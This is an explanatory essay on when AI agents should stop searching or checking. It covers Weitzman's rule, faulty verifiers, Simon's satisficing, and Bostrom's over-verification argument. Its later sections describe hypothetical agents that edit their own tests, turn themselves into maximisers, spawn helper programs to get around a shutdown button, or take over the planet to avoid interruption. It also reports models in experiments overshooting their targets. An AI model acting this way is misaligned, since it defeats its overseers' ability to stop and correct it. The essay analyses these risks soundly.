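Most software draws samples in batches, because drawing them one at a time makes the user wait. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which the agent opens boxes in batches and each batch has a setup cost. When the agent can sample the same source repeatedly, a form of Weitzman's rule still applies: each possible batch has a reservation value, and the agent repeats the batch with the highest one until a result exceeds that value. In the worked example, suppose each round of waiting costs 0.05 on top of 0.02 per draw. Drawing one at a time is then worth 0.63. The best plan is to draw four at a time and stop at a score of about 0.70, which is also the plan's net value. Finding the best batch is easy here but can be computationally intractable when there are many different sources.

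The waiting time is uncertain, so the method of Jacobson and colleagues measures how long the first batch took and uses that to predict the wait for a second. It stops sooner when the server is slow. In simulations where waiting was heavily penalized and larger batches took proportionally longer, it saved 28% of the combined cost of samples and waiting, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When waiting was penalized but batch size did not affect the time, it saved almost nothing over a single fixed batch.

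Weitzman's rule also assumes that one result gives no information about the next. This assumption fails when the agent doesn't know whether the model can solve the problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each attempt costs 0.02. The model solves half of all problems with probability 30% per attempt and never solves the other half. An agent that treats every attempt as an independent 15% chance will always expect to gain from another one, so it will never stop on the problems the model can't solve. An agent that learns from failure lowers its estimate each time. After seven failures, the chance that the problem is solvable is about 7.6%, which makes the next attempt worth 0.3 × 0.076 = 0.023, just above its cost. After eight, the next attempt is worth only 0.016, which is less than its cost, so the agent should stop.

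### When the verifier is wrong

The reservation value is a threshold for the score, but the user cares about the quality of the result. If the verifier makes mistakes, searching for the highest score also favours the results whose scores are most inflated by those mistakes.

If 1% of results in the worked example were worthless but the verifier gave them a near-perfect score, the agent couldn't tell those results apart from excellent ones.

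| Number of samples | Average score of the chosen result | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The score keeps rising with more samples, but true quality peaks at about ten, and the best of 64 is hardly better than a single sample. An agent with a sound result of quality y now has a 1% chance on each draw of replacing it with a worthless one, an expected loss of 0.01y on top of the cost of the draw. That lowers the right threshold from 0.80 to 0.76. If draws were free, the agent would never stop under the original formula, but with this verifier it should stop at 0.87, after about seven draws.

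Whether real reward models behave this way depends on how often they make very large errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse scores that equal true quality plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better result, and more samples keep helping. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, large errors are more common, and an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent result. With enough samples, the chosen result is then no better than one picked at random, and it can be worse if the verifier's errors vary most on poor results. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that heavy tails are harmless when correct responses dominate the highest scores.

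Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all on one set of programming problems. On those problems, accuracy with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, every increase in the number of samples lowered accuracy, and picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses was 8 to 17 points less accurate than taking a single sample.

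The proposed remedy is to score a pool of responses whose correctness is already known, find the number of samples at which accuracy peaks, and use that number as a cap. On the six bad combinations, this raised accuracy by about 9 points over a fixed 32 samples. The check is valid only for sample counts up to the size of the pool, since a fault in the top 0.1% of scores will rarely appear among 32 responses.

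Pass-or-fail tests have a similar limit. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. The first program to pass is correct with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 83%, no matter how many attempts the agent is allowed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such false passes limited the accuracy of repeated attempts, and the best number of attempts was often small. On problems the model cannot solve, every pass is false, so more attempts can only lead the agent to return a wrong answer instead of reporting failure.

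### Whose trade-off is it?

Weitzman's rule requires someone to specify the minimum expected gain in quality that would justify another draw, and few users could do that. Wan and colleagues let people adjust this minimum and suggest a default for those with no strong preference. Kalayci and colleagues offer a version that doesn't require it. The user instead chooses a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9, and the search ends at the first response estimated to reach it. Like a tolerance or a satisficing agent's aspiration level, this target sets in advance how much quality is enough.

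Suppose a user says that any score above 0.7 will do, and the agent has a result at 0.75. The agent should stop, even though the formula gives another draw an expected improvement of 0.031 for a cost of 0.02. The formula values improvements above 0.7 as much as those below, but this user gains nothing from a higher score. If the agent continued, it would be spending the user's money on its own guess about what the user wants, when the user has already told it.

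An agent has two good reasons to depart from a stated tolerance. The first is that the tolerance is evidently a mistake. If the company with the database asks for a margin of 0.02 percentage points when it meant 2, the formula requires about 24 million checks, which would cost $1.2 million. If it asks for 20 points, 25 checks are enough, but the result will be almost useless. The company hasn't really chosen the trade-off it asked for in either case. The agent should ask what margin the company meant, since asking is much less trouble than making either mistake.

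The second is high stakes that the user may not have considered. Suppose the agent discovers that a hospital will use the records to set drug doses. The company accepted a 5% risk for itself, but patients who never agreed to that risk would bear part of the harm. The company may also have picked 95% only because it is customary. Both points weaken the claim that the tolerance already reflects everything that matters.

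The case against departing from the user's tolerance is that the agent may be wrong about the stakes, and the user may have considered them carefully and planned other checks that the agent can't see. A user also can't budget for a task if the agent treats the tolerance as optional. The agent can usually raise its concern without acting on it. It can deliver the estimate at the agreed margin, explain why the hospital's use may need a smaller one, and let the company decide whether to halve the margin, which would take about 7,200 more checks and cost $360. Doing extra work without permission is easier to defend when the agent can't reach anyone and its next step is irreversible, but even then it can often wait.

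## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

To use Weitzman's rule, an agent has to know how much effort another draw takes and how likely each score is. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely know these things when they face a complicated choice, and he described a simpler way to search. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price, receives offers one at a time and takes the first one that is at least that high. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, a term from psychology. In a 1956 paper, he named this way of choosing "satisficing".

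### Aspiration levels

A satisficing agent examines options in sequence, accepts the first one that meets its aspiration level and stops looking. It also adjusts the level with experience, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are scarce. An agent that set an impossible level and never lowered it would search forever. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for new kinds of options, a response Simon associated with more persistent searchers. For example, if none of its programs runs in under a second, it can accept two seconds or try a different algorithm.

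Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon looked for a move that clearly led to a win, instead of comparing all the moves to find the best, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. The saving depends on being able to recognise a won position. Similarly, an agent gains nothing from setting an aspiration level if it can't tell whether a draft meets that level.

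### The cost of a wrong level

In the earlier worked example, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each draw costs 0.02 and the reservation value is 0.80. An agent with aspiration level a needs 1/(1 − a) draws on average, and the score it accepts averages (1 + a)/2. Its net value is therefore

(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

| Aspiration level | Average draws | Average accepted score | Net value |
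|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A level of 0.70 loses less than 0.02 compared with the best possible rule, while a level of 0.95 loses more than 0.22. Raising the level above 0.80 can add at most 0.10 to the average score, but the number of draws grows without limit. An agent that is unsure of the right level should therefore aim low, at least when scores have a ceiling like this. But if one draw in a hundred were worth fifty times as much as the rest, an agent with a low level would usually stop before finding one of those draws.

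Adjusting the level makes up for most of the loss from starting at a bad one. Suppose the agent starts at 0.95 and lowers its level by 0.05 after each disappointing draw, accepting an earlier draft if it now qualifies. It stops after 3.7 draws on average and nets 0.78. If it lowers the level by only 0.01 each time, it takes 7 draws and still nets 0.78. Neither version requires knowing the distribution of scores, but it helps to know roughly how much each draw subtracts from the net score. If each draw subtracted 0.08, the faster version would net 0.55 and the slower one only 0.36, while the best possible rule would net 0.60.

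### How satisficing differs from maximising

A satisficer with a level of 0.80 behaves exactly like a maximiser that subtracts 0.02 for each draw. If that deduction falls to 0.005, the maximiser raises its threshold to 0.90. The satisficer stays at 0.80 because its level came from the user's needs or past searches, not from the deduction.

A satisficer also differs from an agent that maximises a capped utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose the database agent gets a utility of 1 if its estimate is within 2 points of the true share and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from being closer than 2 points, but it does gain from a higher chance of being within that range. After 2,401 records that chance is 95%, and a satisficer with a target of 95% would stop. Checking as many again would raise the chance to more than 99%, so if checks were free, the maximiser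 would work through the whole database and then look for mistakes in its own checking, much like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined agent that never stops counting its paperclips.

*Mild optimization*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, makes the same point with the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink but might paint more in case something is wrong with the first.

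### Is it only a cheap way to maximise?

Simon supplied arguments for both sides of this dispute. The appendix to the 1955 paper works out the best acceptance price for each day of the house sale. This price equals the amount the seller can expect by refusing today's offers and choosing well from tomorrow on, so it is a reservation value. In 1961 the economist George Stigler built a theory of search on this idea. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon allowed that aspiration levels might adjust over the long run until satisficing gave the same choices as maximising with search costs. On that view, a satisficer is a maximiser with limited time who uses an aspiration level as a rough estimate of the reservation value.

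But the seller in Simon's appendix needs to know the probability of every offer on every later day, and real decision makers usually know much less. In the 1930s Simon studied two officials in Milwaukee who shared the funding of the city's playgrounds. They couldn't follow the textbook economic rule of moving money between maintenance and supervision until an extra dollar did equal good in either. Nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved, and one official thought of a playground as a green space while the other thought of it as a place where adults guided children's play.

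To calculate its best aspiration level before it starts, an agent would need estimates of costs and scores, and making those takes work. It would first have to decide how much work to put into the estimates, which is another stopping problem with unknown costs, and so on. To start at all, the agent must at some point act on a rule that it hasn't optimised.

This regress rules out an agent that optimises every one of its own decisions, but we can still judge an agent's rule by a maximising standard. A developer can run thousands of searches with different aspiration levels and give the agent the one with the highest average net value. Simon accepted that comparing two procedures usually requires some broader criterion of rationality. The regress also matters less in practice than in theory. In the worked example, replacing an aspiration level of 0.70 with the best one would gain 0.017 per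 search, which is less than one draw subtracts from net value, so finding the best level isn't worthwhile for an agent doing a single search.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger claim, that it can be reasonable to choose less than the best even when the better option is just as easy to get. In one example, an office worker who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free snack but turns it down because they are fine as they are. In the moral version of the claim, any act with good enough consequences is right. Slote thought this was closer to common sense than a duty always to do the most good.

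An act can make things much worse and still leave them good enough. Satisficing therefore seems to permit a murder as long as the total outcome stays above the threshold, which explains the title of *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023). The "still" refers to a newer version of satisficing, in which the effort an act would take determines what counts as good enough.

An AI agent can stop without relying on Slote's claim. If the user asked for a score of at least 0.70 and the agent already has two finished drafts, scoring 0.75 and 0.90, it should hand over the better one. Simon considered the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers come one at a time, so the seller never chooses between them.

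### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Some AI safety researchers hoped that satisficing would make a very capable agent safe, because the agent would stop once it had achieved enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that it might not. His satisficer has a utility equal to the number of paperclips it makes and a target of 9. It is content when its expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability, reaches that target. A 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. The argument then goes as follows:

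1. The agent accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to the target.
2. A maximiser with the same utility achieves at least as much on average, because it always takes the best action and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
3. So if the satisficer has a plan that would meet the target, turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that maximiser would also meet it.
4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer.

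Armstrong concluded that without a well-made ban on such rewriting, we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

Armstrong noted that the second premise may not hold if other people penalise an agent for being a maximiser. A commenter added that a satisficer might make modest demands to avoid opposition. The larger problem is that the premises don't show that a satisficer would want to become a maximiser. They show that becoming one is acceptable to the agent, but many other actions may be acceptable too, and the premises don't determine which one it will pick.

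A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target.

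The example works because Sally cannot commit to a plan. If she could decide before the toss to refuse the first prize, she would meet her target without rewriting anything. Armstrong replied that she would then be acting like a maximiser anyway. That is true in this game, where only the best plan meets the target, but with a target of 8.5 she could take the 9 and remain as she was.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong's satisficer was "already a pure maximiser". Its utility rises with every paperclip, and the target is a separate restriction, so the agent has no reason to preserve that restriction. If the target were part of the utility, so that anything above 9 counted as 9, the agent would be indifferent to becoming a maximiser. If its utility were 1 for an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise, it would refuse to become one. Armstrong answered that these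 agents are maximisers of a bounded utility, and that the remaining disagreement was about terminology.

The objection does limit the conclusion. Simon's satisficer doesn't rank possible versions of itself by expected utility. It takes the first adequate option it finds, so whether it becomes a maximiser depends partly on the order of its search. But the same problem can arise without self-modification. An agent that can start other agents might find that the easiest way to get a program running fast enough is to tell another agent to make it as fast as possible. The second agent would have no reason to stop once the program was fast enough for the first.

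Armstrong later described a class of exceptions in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). These agents maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f is a function. Suppose f is highest when the agent expects exactly 9 paperclips. A maximiser would make far more, so becoming one would be a failure by the agent's own standard.

### Designs for agents that hold back

Arbital uses the term mild optimisation for the behaviour wanted in the paint example, where an AI paints one car pink and stops. Satisficing permits this but doesn't guarantee it, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes a threshold of 0.95. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, meaning that a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it might also approve of building a maximiser.

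The quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, chooses at random from the top fraction of ordinary options, such as the best 1%, instead of choosing the best one. This limits how much the selection can raise the risk of disaster. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, then at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% is, even if every catastrophic plan looks excellent. The method would also help with the faulty verifier from the earlier example. The highest-scoring of 200 results has an average true quality of only 0.13, while one picked at random from the top 20 averages about 0.86.

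The quantilizer in that example still makes 200 draws. It limits how extreme the chosen result is, but it doesn't limit effort, so it needs a separate stopping rule. Arbital also points out that a quantilizer will usually miss good results if they are very rare among ordinary options.

Aspiration-based agents try to make the expected result equal a given value, so overshooting is as bad as falling short. This is possible whenever the value lies between the lowest and highest expected results the agent could achieve. The crudest method would be to randomise between those extremes. An agent asked to restore the earth's earlier climate might then gamble between an ice age and runaway heating, with the odds chosen to make the average temperature right. The proposed algorithm avoids this by randomising between moderate actions at each step, one expected to give slightly too much and one slightly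 too little. Many plans have the same expected result, so the agent can choose a safe one. But the average can be right even if no possible outcome is. For example, an agent asked for four apples in a shop that sells packs of three could buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, which averages four apples but always gives three or six.

Developers can apply satisficing to the output of language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It adjusts the probabilities of candidate tokens as the model writes, and pushes for more harmlessness only when the response is otherwise expected to fall below the threshold. In a preliminary test on a small open model, GPT-4 judged harmless more than 90% of the responses that scored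 at least −12 on a scale from −36 to 0. When helpfulness was the main goal, SITAlign beat the leading earlier method by 22.3% on how often GPT-4 rated its response better or equal.

The threshold applies to the expected score, so individual responses can fall below it, and a threshold of −12 could still let through up to one harmful response in ten. SITAlign also satisfices only on the secondary qualities and has no level of helpfulness at which to stop.

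### Models that lose hold of a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep a quantity at a sensible level over many steps. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and four tasks:

- harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows more slowly when fewer remain
- keep one bodily quantity near a target while random changes push it up or down
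- do the same for two independent quantities
- divide up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which yields less the more it has already received

Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step the model saw the history and its rewards, and replied only with numbers. The rewards fell when a quantity went too far above its target.

Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two they often started well and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at every step although it was already high, and that quantity ended 227 above target. In another run, at steps where it should have added zero, the model added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. Near the end it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above target.

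In the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided the units fairly evenly between the two goals, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first. The first goal ended with 1,076 units and the second with 154. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that telling the models to balance the goals helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure, and that models that had drifted usually didn't recover.

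Pihlakas and Kuriakose published individual runs and raw logs instead of failure rates, arguing that averages would hide when and how each run went wrong. The experiments show that this drift happens but not how often, and ten runs per model would allow only a rough estimate. The resemblance to a runaway maximiser may also be superficial. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying patterns in their own recent replies, and a sequence like 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue without any desire for more. Their other suggested explanations include training that rewards models for maximising. Showing the model only the current state would be one way to test the copying explanation. The tasks don't require the history, so if the drift disappeared without it, copying would be the likely cause.

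The models also had no way to end a run, so the experiments tested whether they could keep doing nothing when that was right, which is only part of knowing when to stop. *SimulCost* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. Its models choose settings for physics simulations, where finer settings give more accuracy but take more computation. The models were less efficient on average when the accuracy requirement was loose, because they often chose much finer settings than the task needed. They also stopped searching too soon, accepting the first setting that gave a stable answer when one that took less computation would have been enough. Part of the cause seems to be a tendency to repeat the same values. Llama-3-70B, an open model, chose 0.5 for one setting in 97% of cases.

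## The argument that an agent would never stop checking

If checking used no resources, a maximiser would keep going through the company's whole database, long after a satisficer had stopped at 2,401 records. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable maximiser might never stop, even if its task were small and seemed finished.

### A million paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and turns the earth into paperclips. Limiting the number may not make it stop. An agent that wants at least one million has a reason to continue after the millionth, because it may have miscounted and extra paperclips do no harm. An agent that wants exactly one million won't make extra ones, but it can still count them again, inspect each one again, and build more computers to look for mistakes in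 its own reasoning, since even its memories of making them may be false. A wider target, between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't help, because the agent can't be certain of having hit that either. Bostrom concludes that the agent would quite possibly always expect to gain more by continuing than by halting.

One name for this is the over-verification problem. The argument has four premises:

1. The goal is bounded. Once exactly a million paperclips exist, nothing can improve the result.
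2. The agent can never be certain that it has reached the goal.
3. Another check always raises the chance of success, however slightly.
4. Checking uses up nothing that the agent cares about.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in the talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no extra points for extra buckets and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. It keeps fetching water anyway, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares blames the instruction to maximise the *expected* score, which makes a limited goal open-ended. The score also leaves out the other things Mickey cares about.

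### How many checks pay

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The agent has finished its task, but there is a 5% chance of an error that it hasn't noticed. Each check has a 50% chance of catching the error if there is one, and the agent repairs whatever it catches. Each check therefore halves the risk and is worth the amount by which the risk falls.

| Checks made | Risk that an error remains | Gain from the latest check |
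|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.0008 |

If each check costs 0.001, the fifth is worth making and the sixth isn't. If checks are free, every check is worth making and there is no last one. An agent with the instruction "be 99% sure" stops after three, whatever a check costs. (The table gives the risk as seen from the start. After a run of checks that find nothing, the risk is very slightly higher, but the stopping points are the same.)

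The argument holds only if checks cost nothing at all. At a cost of one millionth per check, the agent makes 15 checks, and at one billionth it makes 25. The number would be larger if the checks lost their value more slowly. For example, if the risk fell to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level, an agent facing a cost of one billionth per check would still stop after about 7,070 checks. A commenter on *utility functions without a maximum*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that economists usually get a finite answer to questions like this because they assume that each extra unit brings less benefit and costs more.

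Even if checking used no resources, checking for ever would be a bad plan for an agent that has to deliver something. Bostrom's agent already has its paperclips while it counts them, but the database agent's estimate is worth nothing to the company until the agent hands it over. *The Doubling Box*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar puzzle. A box is worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 8.75 on the third and so on towards 10, and there is no penalty for waiting. Taking the box on any day is worse than taking it a day later, but someone who always waits gets nothing. Since no day is best, "maximise" is not a usable instruction, and choosing a day arbitrarily is better than always waiting.

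If each day of waiting took 1% off the value of the box, the best day would be the sixth. Discounting ends the wait because waiting postpones the whole reward. It would not stop every agent that gives less weight to the future, however. Bostrom points out that such an agent discounts later costs as well as later gains, so a project that will be worth its cost in a hundred years still looks worthwhile today.

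### Certainty and the value of another look

An agent knows how many paperclips exist only through its senses and memory, and either could be wrong. That is hard to dispute, although real programs sometimes treat near-certainty as certainty by accident. A program that stored its chance of success in the standard 64-bit format would round it to exactly 1 after 50 checks in the example, and would calculate no gain from a fifty-first. But rounding is not a reliable way to stop a dangerous machine, because the same program could go on for about another thousand checks if it stored its chance of failure instead.

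The premise that another check always helps is easier to doubt. Suppose that one check in a thousand raises a false alarm about a sound result, and the agent's "repair" then breaks it. After five checks that find nothing, a sixth is more likely to break a sound result than to fix a faulty one, so the agent should stop even if checking takes no time or effort. A more careful agent could confirm each alarm before changing anything, and an ideal reasoner can ignore a misleading check. The premise is plausible for the extremely capable agent that Bostrom had in mind, but not for one that edits files whenever it checks them.

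### What checking costs the agent

The argument depends mostly on the premise that checking is free. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the broader claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal would seek resources and better computers. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs will be low for a superintelligent agent means assuming something about its desires. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any desires, which makes it hard to assume, without looking at the agent, that endless checking would frustrate none of them. Bostrom can reply that the paperclip agent has only one goal by definition. The argument then holds for that agent, but it gives no reason to expect people to build one like it.

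In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power, objecting that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. The point also applies to checking, since an agent with other work to do takes effort away from that work each time it checks again.

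Extra goals help only if checking interferes with them, though, as it would with starting new work, saving electricity or leaving the agent's surroundings as they are. An agent that cares only about the hundred tasks it has finished could go on rechecking their results for ever. In *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter remarked that no one would pay the electricity bill for an AI that never stopped optimising. That cost falls on the owner, so it stops the agent only if the agent cares about it too or the owner can still switch the agent off.

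Another commenter proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. Someone replied that making paperclips disturbs the world a little, so the ban on disturbance could only start once the paperclips were made, and before then the agent might get rid of everyone who could interfere. A ban that allowed small disturbances from the start would avoid this, but someone would have to define "small".

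Large-scale checking can also put the goal at risk. If an agent seized a country's computers to recount its paperclips, people might fight back and destroy the paperclips or the agent. After 20 checks in the worked example, another check raises the chance of success by only about one in 42 million. If seizing the computers had even a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the result, the agent would do better not to seize them.

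This argument limits how the agent checks more than how long it checks, since quietly recounting the paperclips provokes no one. It also assumes that people could still interfere with the agent, but in Bostrom's examples the agent is too powerful for anyone to stop. A slightly weaker agent can even have a reason to act before people interfere. One member of the reading group imagined an agent that takes over the planet so that nobody can interrupt it, and much later makes exactly ten paperclips in a heavily defended factory.

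### Deadlines and recurring tasks

Time limits are another possible remedy. In Gallow's example, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

The example works well up to the moment of delivery, because "as soon as possible" discourages checks that would delay it. Afterwards, the agent can still wonder whether it brought milk or cream. Checking no longer delays anything, and it still has some value because discovering a mistake sooner would let the agent bring the right carton sooner.

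A fixed deadline works better. If the agent must deliver the milk within ten minutes, no later check can change whether it succeeded. An agent that doubts everything could also doubt its clock, so it would still have a tiny reason to continue if checking used no resources, but even a slight use of resources would outweigh that reason. A deadline also doesn't limit what the agent does in the meantime, which is a larger weakness. The agent could send fifty couriers to fifty shops to make sure that one arrives. The organiser's notes in *Superintelligence 12* claim only that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable.

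An agent with a recurring goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips every year, has a reason to limit its checking, because each recount of this year's paperclips takes machines and time away from making next year's. Provoking people would also put every later year at risk, so an agent that expected to work for another 50 years would have about 50 times as much at stake. Recurring goals may therefore reduce over-verification, but they would also give the agent more reason to protect its factory and prevent anyone from switching it off, which may be a worse problem.

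### Writing the tolerance into the goal

The agent in the worked example stops after three checks if it only has to be 99% sure. A tolerance like this has to apply to the agent's work as well as its search for a plan, so that it stops acting once the remaining risk is acceptable. Bostrom considers an agent that stops looking for a plan once it finds one with at least a 95% chance of success. The first such plan it finds might be the one that maximises the chance of success, which is another way for a satisficer to end up as a maximiser. The threshold limits the search for a plan but not the effort the plan requires.

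A 99% standard gives an agent a point at which to stop, unless the agent tries to maximise its chance of having met that standard. Suppose it thinks the original risk was probably 5%, but gives a 10% chance that it was 20%. Its overall estimate of the risk is then 6.5%, and three checks bring that down to 0.8%. An agent that stops when its overall estimate falls below 1% can stop there, because the estimate already includes its doubt about the original risk. An agent that *maximises* the chance of having met the standard keeps going, because it is only 90% sure that it has. It makes two more checks in case the original risk was 20%, then considers the chance that it was 40%, and so on, always finding another reason to check.

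A tolerance can also be impossible to reach, as it was when more votes couldn't correct a model's own errors. If one percentage point of the original 5% comes from a wrong idea of what counts as a paperclip, recounting never quite brings the risk down to 1%, and the agent that was supposed to stop after three checks never stops. It needs a second rule that when more checks of the same kind barely change the estimate, it should try another kind or report that the tolerance can't be met.

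An agent could also become 99% sure more easily by changing its belief instead of the world. In an endnote about an AI that works for reward tokens, Bostrom explains that fooling itself into believing it has the tokens would achieve the AI's goal if it wants to be in that state of belief, but not if it wants the tokens themselves. Unlike "make a million paperclips", the goal "be 99% sure that you have made a million paperclips" is partly about the agent's own mind. A coding agent that must make every test pass has a similar shortcut if it can edit the tests.

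It is safer to keep the tolerance outside the agent's goal and have the harness end the run when independent evidence shows the tolerance is met. This works as long as the agent doesn't try to get around it, but Soares warns that a capable maximiser would have an incentive to try. Even if its goal changed to "be suspended" when someone pressed a button, it might meet the technical definition of suspension while another program it had started kept filling the cauldron.

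### Present language models

This argument concerns agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility. The basic loops of Codex and Claude Code don't calculate whether another check would raise the chance of success, though training might have produced something like that calculation inside the model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, produces agents that maximise the stated objective. But if developers can't reliably give a system the objective they chose, they can't reliably give it restraint either, and the paper argues for a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

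Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand instructions in context. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and mentioned suffering and saving lives. The answer shows that the model can recognise competing aims, but one reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do three hundred steps into a task.

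Present models sometimes recheck finished work, but that doesn't make them Bostrom's maximiser. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such behaviour to goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information, or a verifier in a team of agents keeps rejecting answers, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. An ideal maximiser would stop before its checks began to lower the chance of success.

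Changing the penalty for each check would help to tell the two apart. If the penalty in the worked example rose from 0.001 to 0.01, a maximiser that took it into account would make two checks instead of five. An agent that was rechecking because a subgoal had taken over would probably make as many as before.

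## Anytime algorithms and the value of further thinking

A chess program that thinks for another minute works out more of what follows from a position it already had in full, and it collects no new data. The extra thinking still takes time, so the program has to decide whether it is worth continuing, just as an agent that gathers samples has to decide whether another sample is worth taking. The program's decision is further complicated because deciding when to stop thinking also takes thought.

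### Programs that always have an answer

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so objects come into view at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A procedure that takes five seconds and gives no result until then is useless for an object that reaches the end in four.

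Dean and Boddy's solution was a class of procedures they named anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, and its answers improve predictably with time. Eric Horvitz had described essentially the same idea in 1987 as "flexible computation". A route planner that starts with any route and keeps looking for ways to shorten it is an anytime algorithm, since it always has a complete route to return.

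The performance profile of an anytime algorithm is the curve of its expected quality against time. Developers usually measure it by running the algorithm on many past problems. Suppose that after t seconds the expected quality is

1 − e^(−t/10)

on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each second costs 0.01 on the same scale. The expected quality is then rising at a rate of 0.1 × e^(−t/10) per second. Further thinking is worthwhile until this rate falls to 0.01, which happens at t = 10 × ln 10, or about 23 seconds, when the quality is 0.90.

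| Seconds | Expected quality | Quality less cost | Gain from the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.019 |
| 23 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
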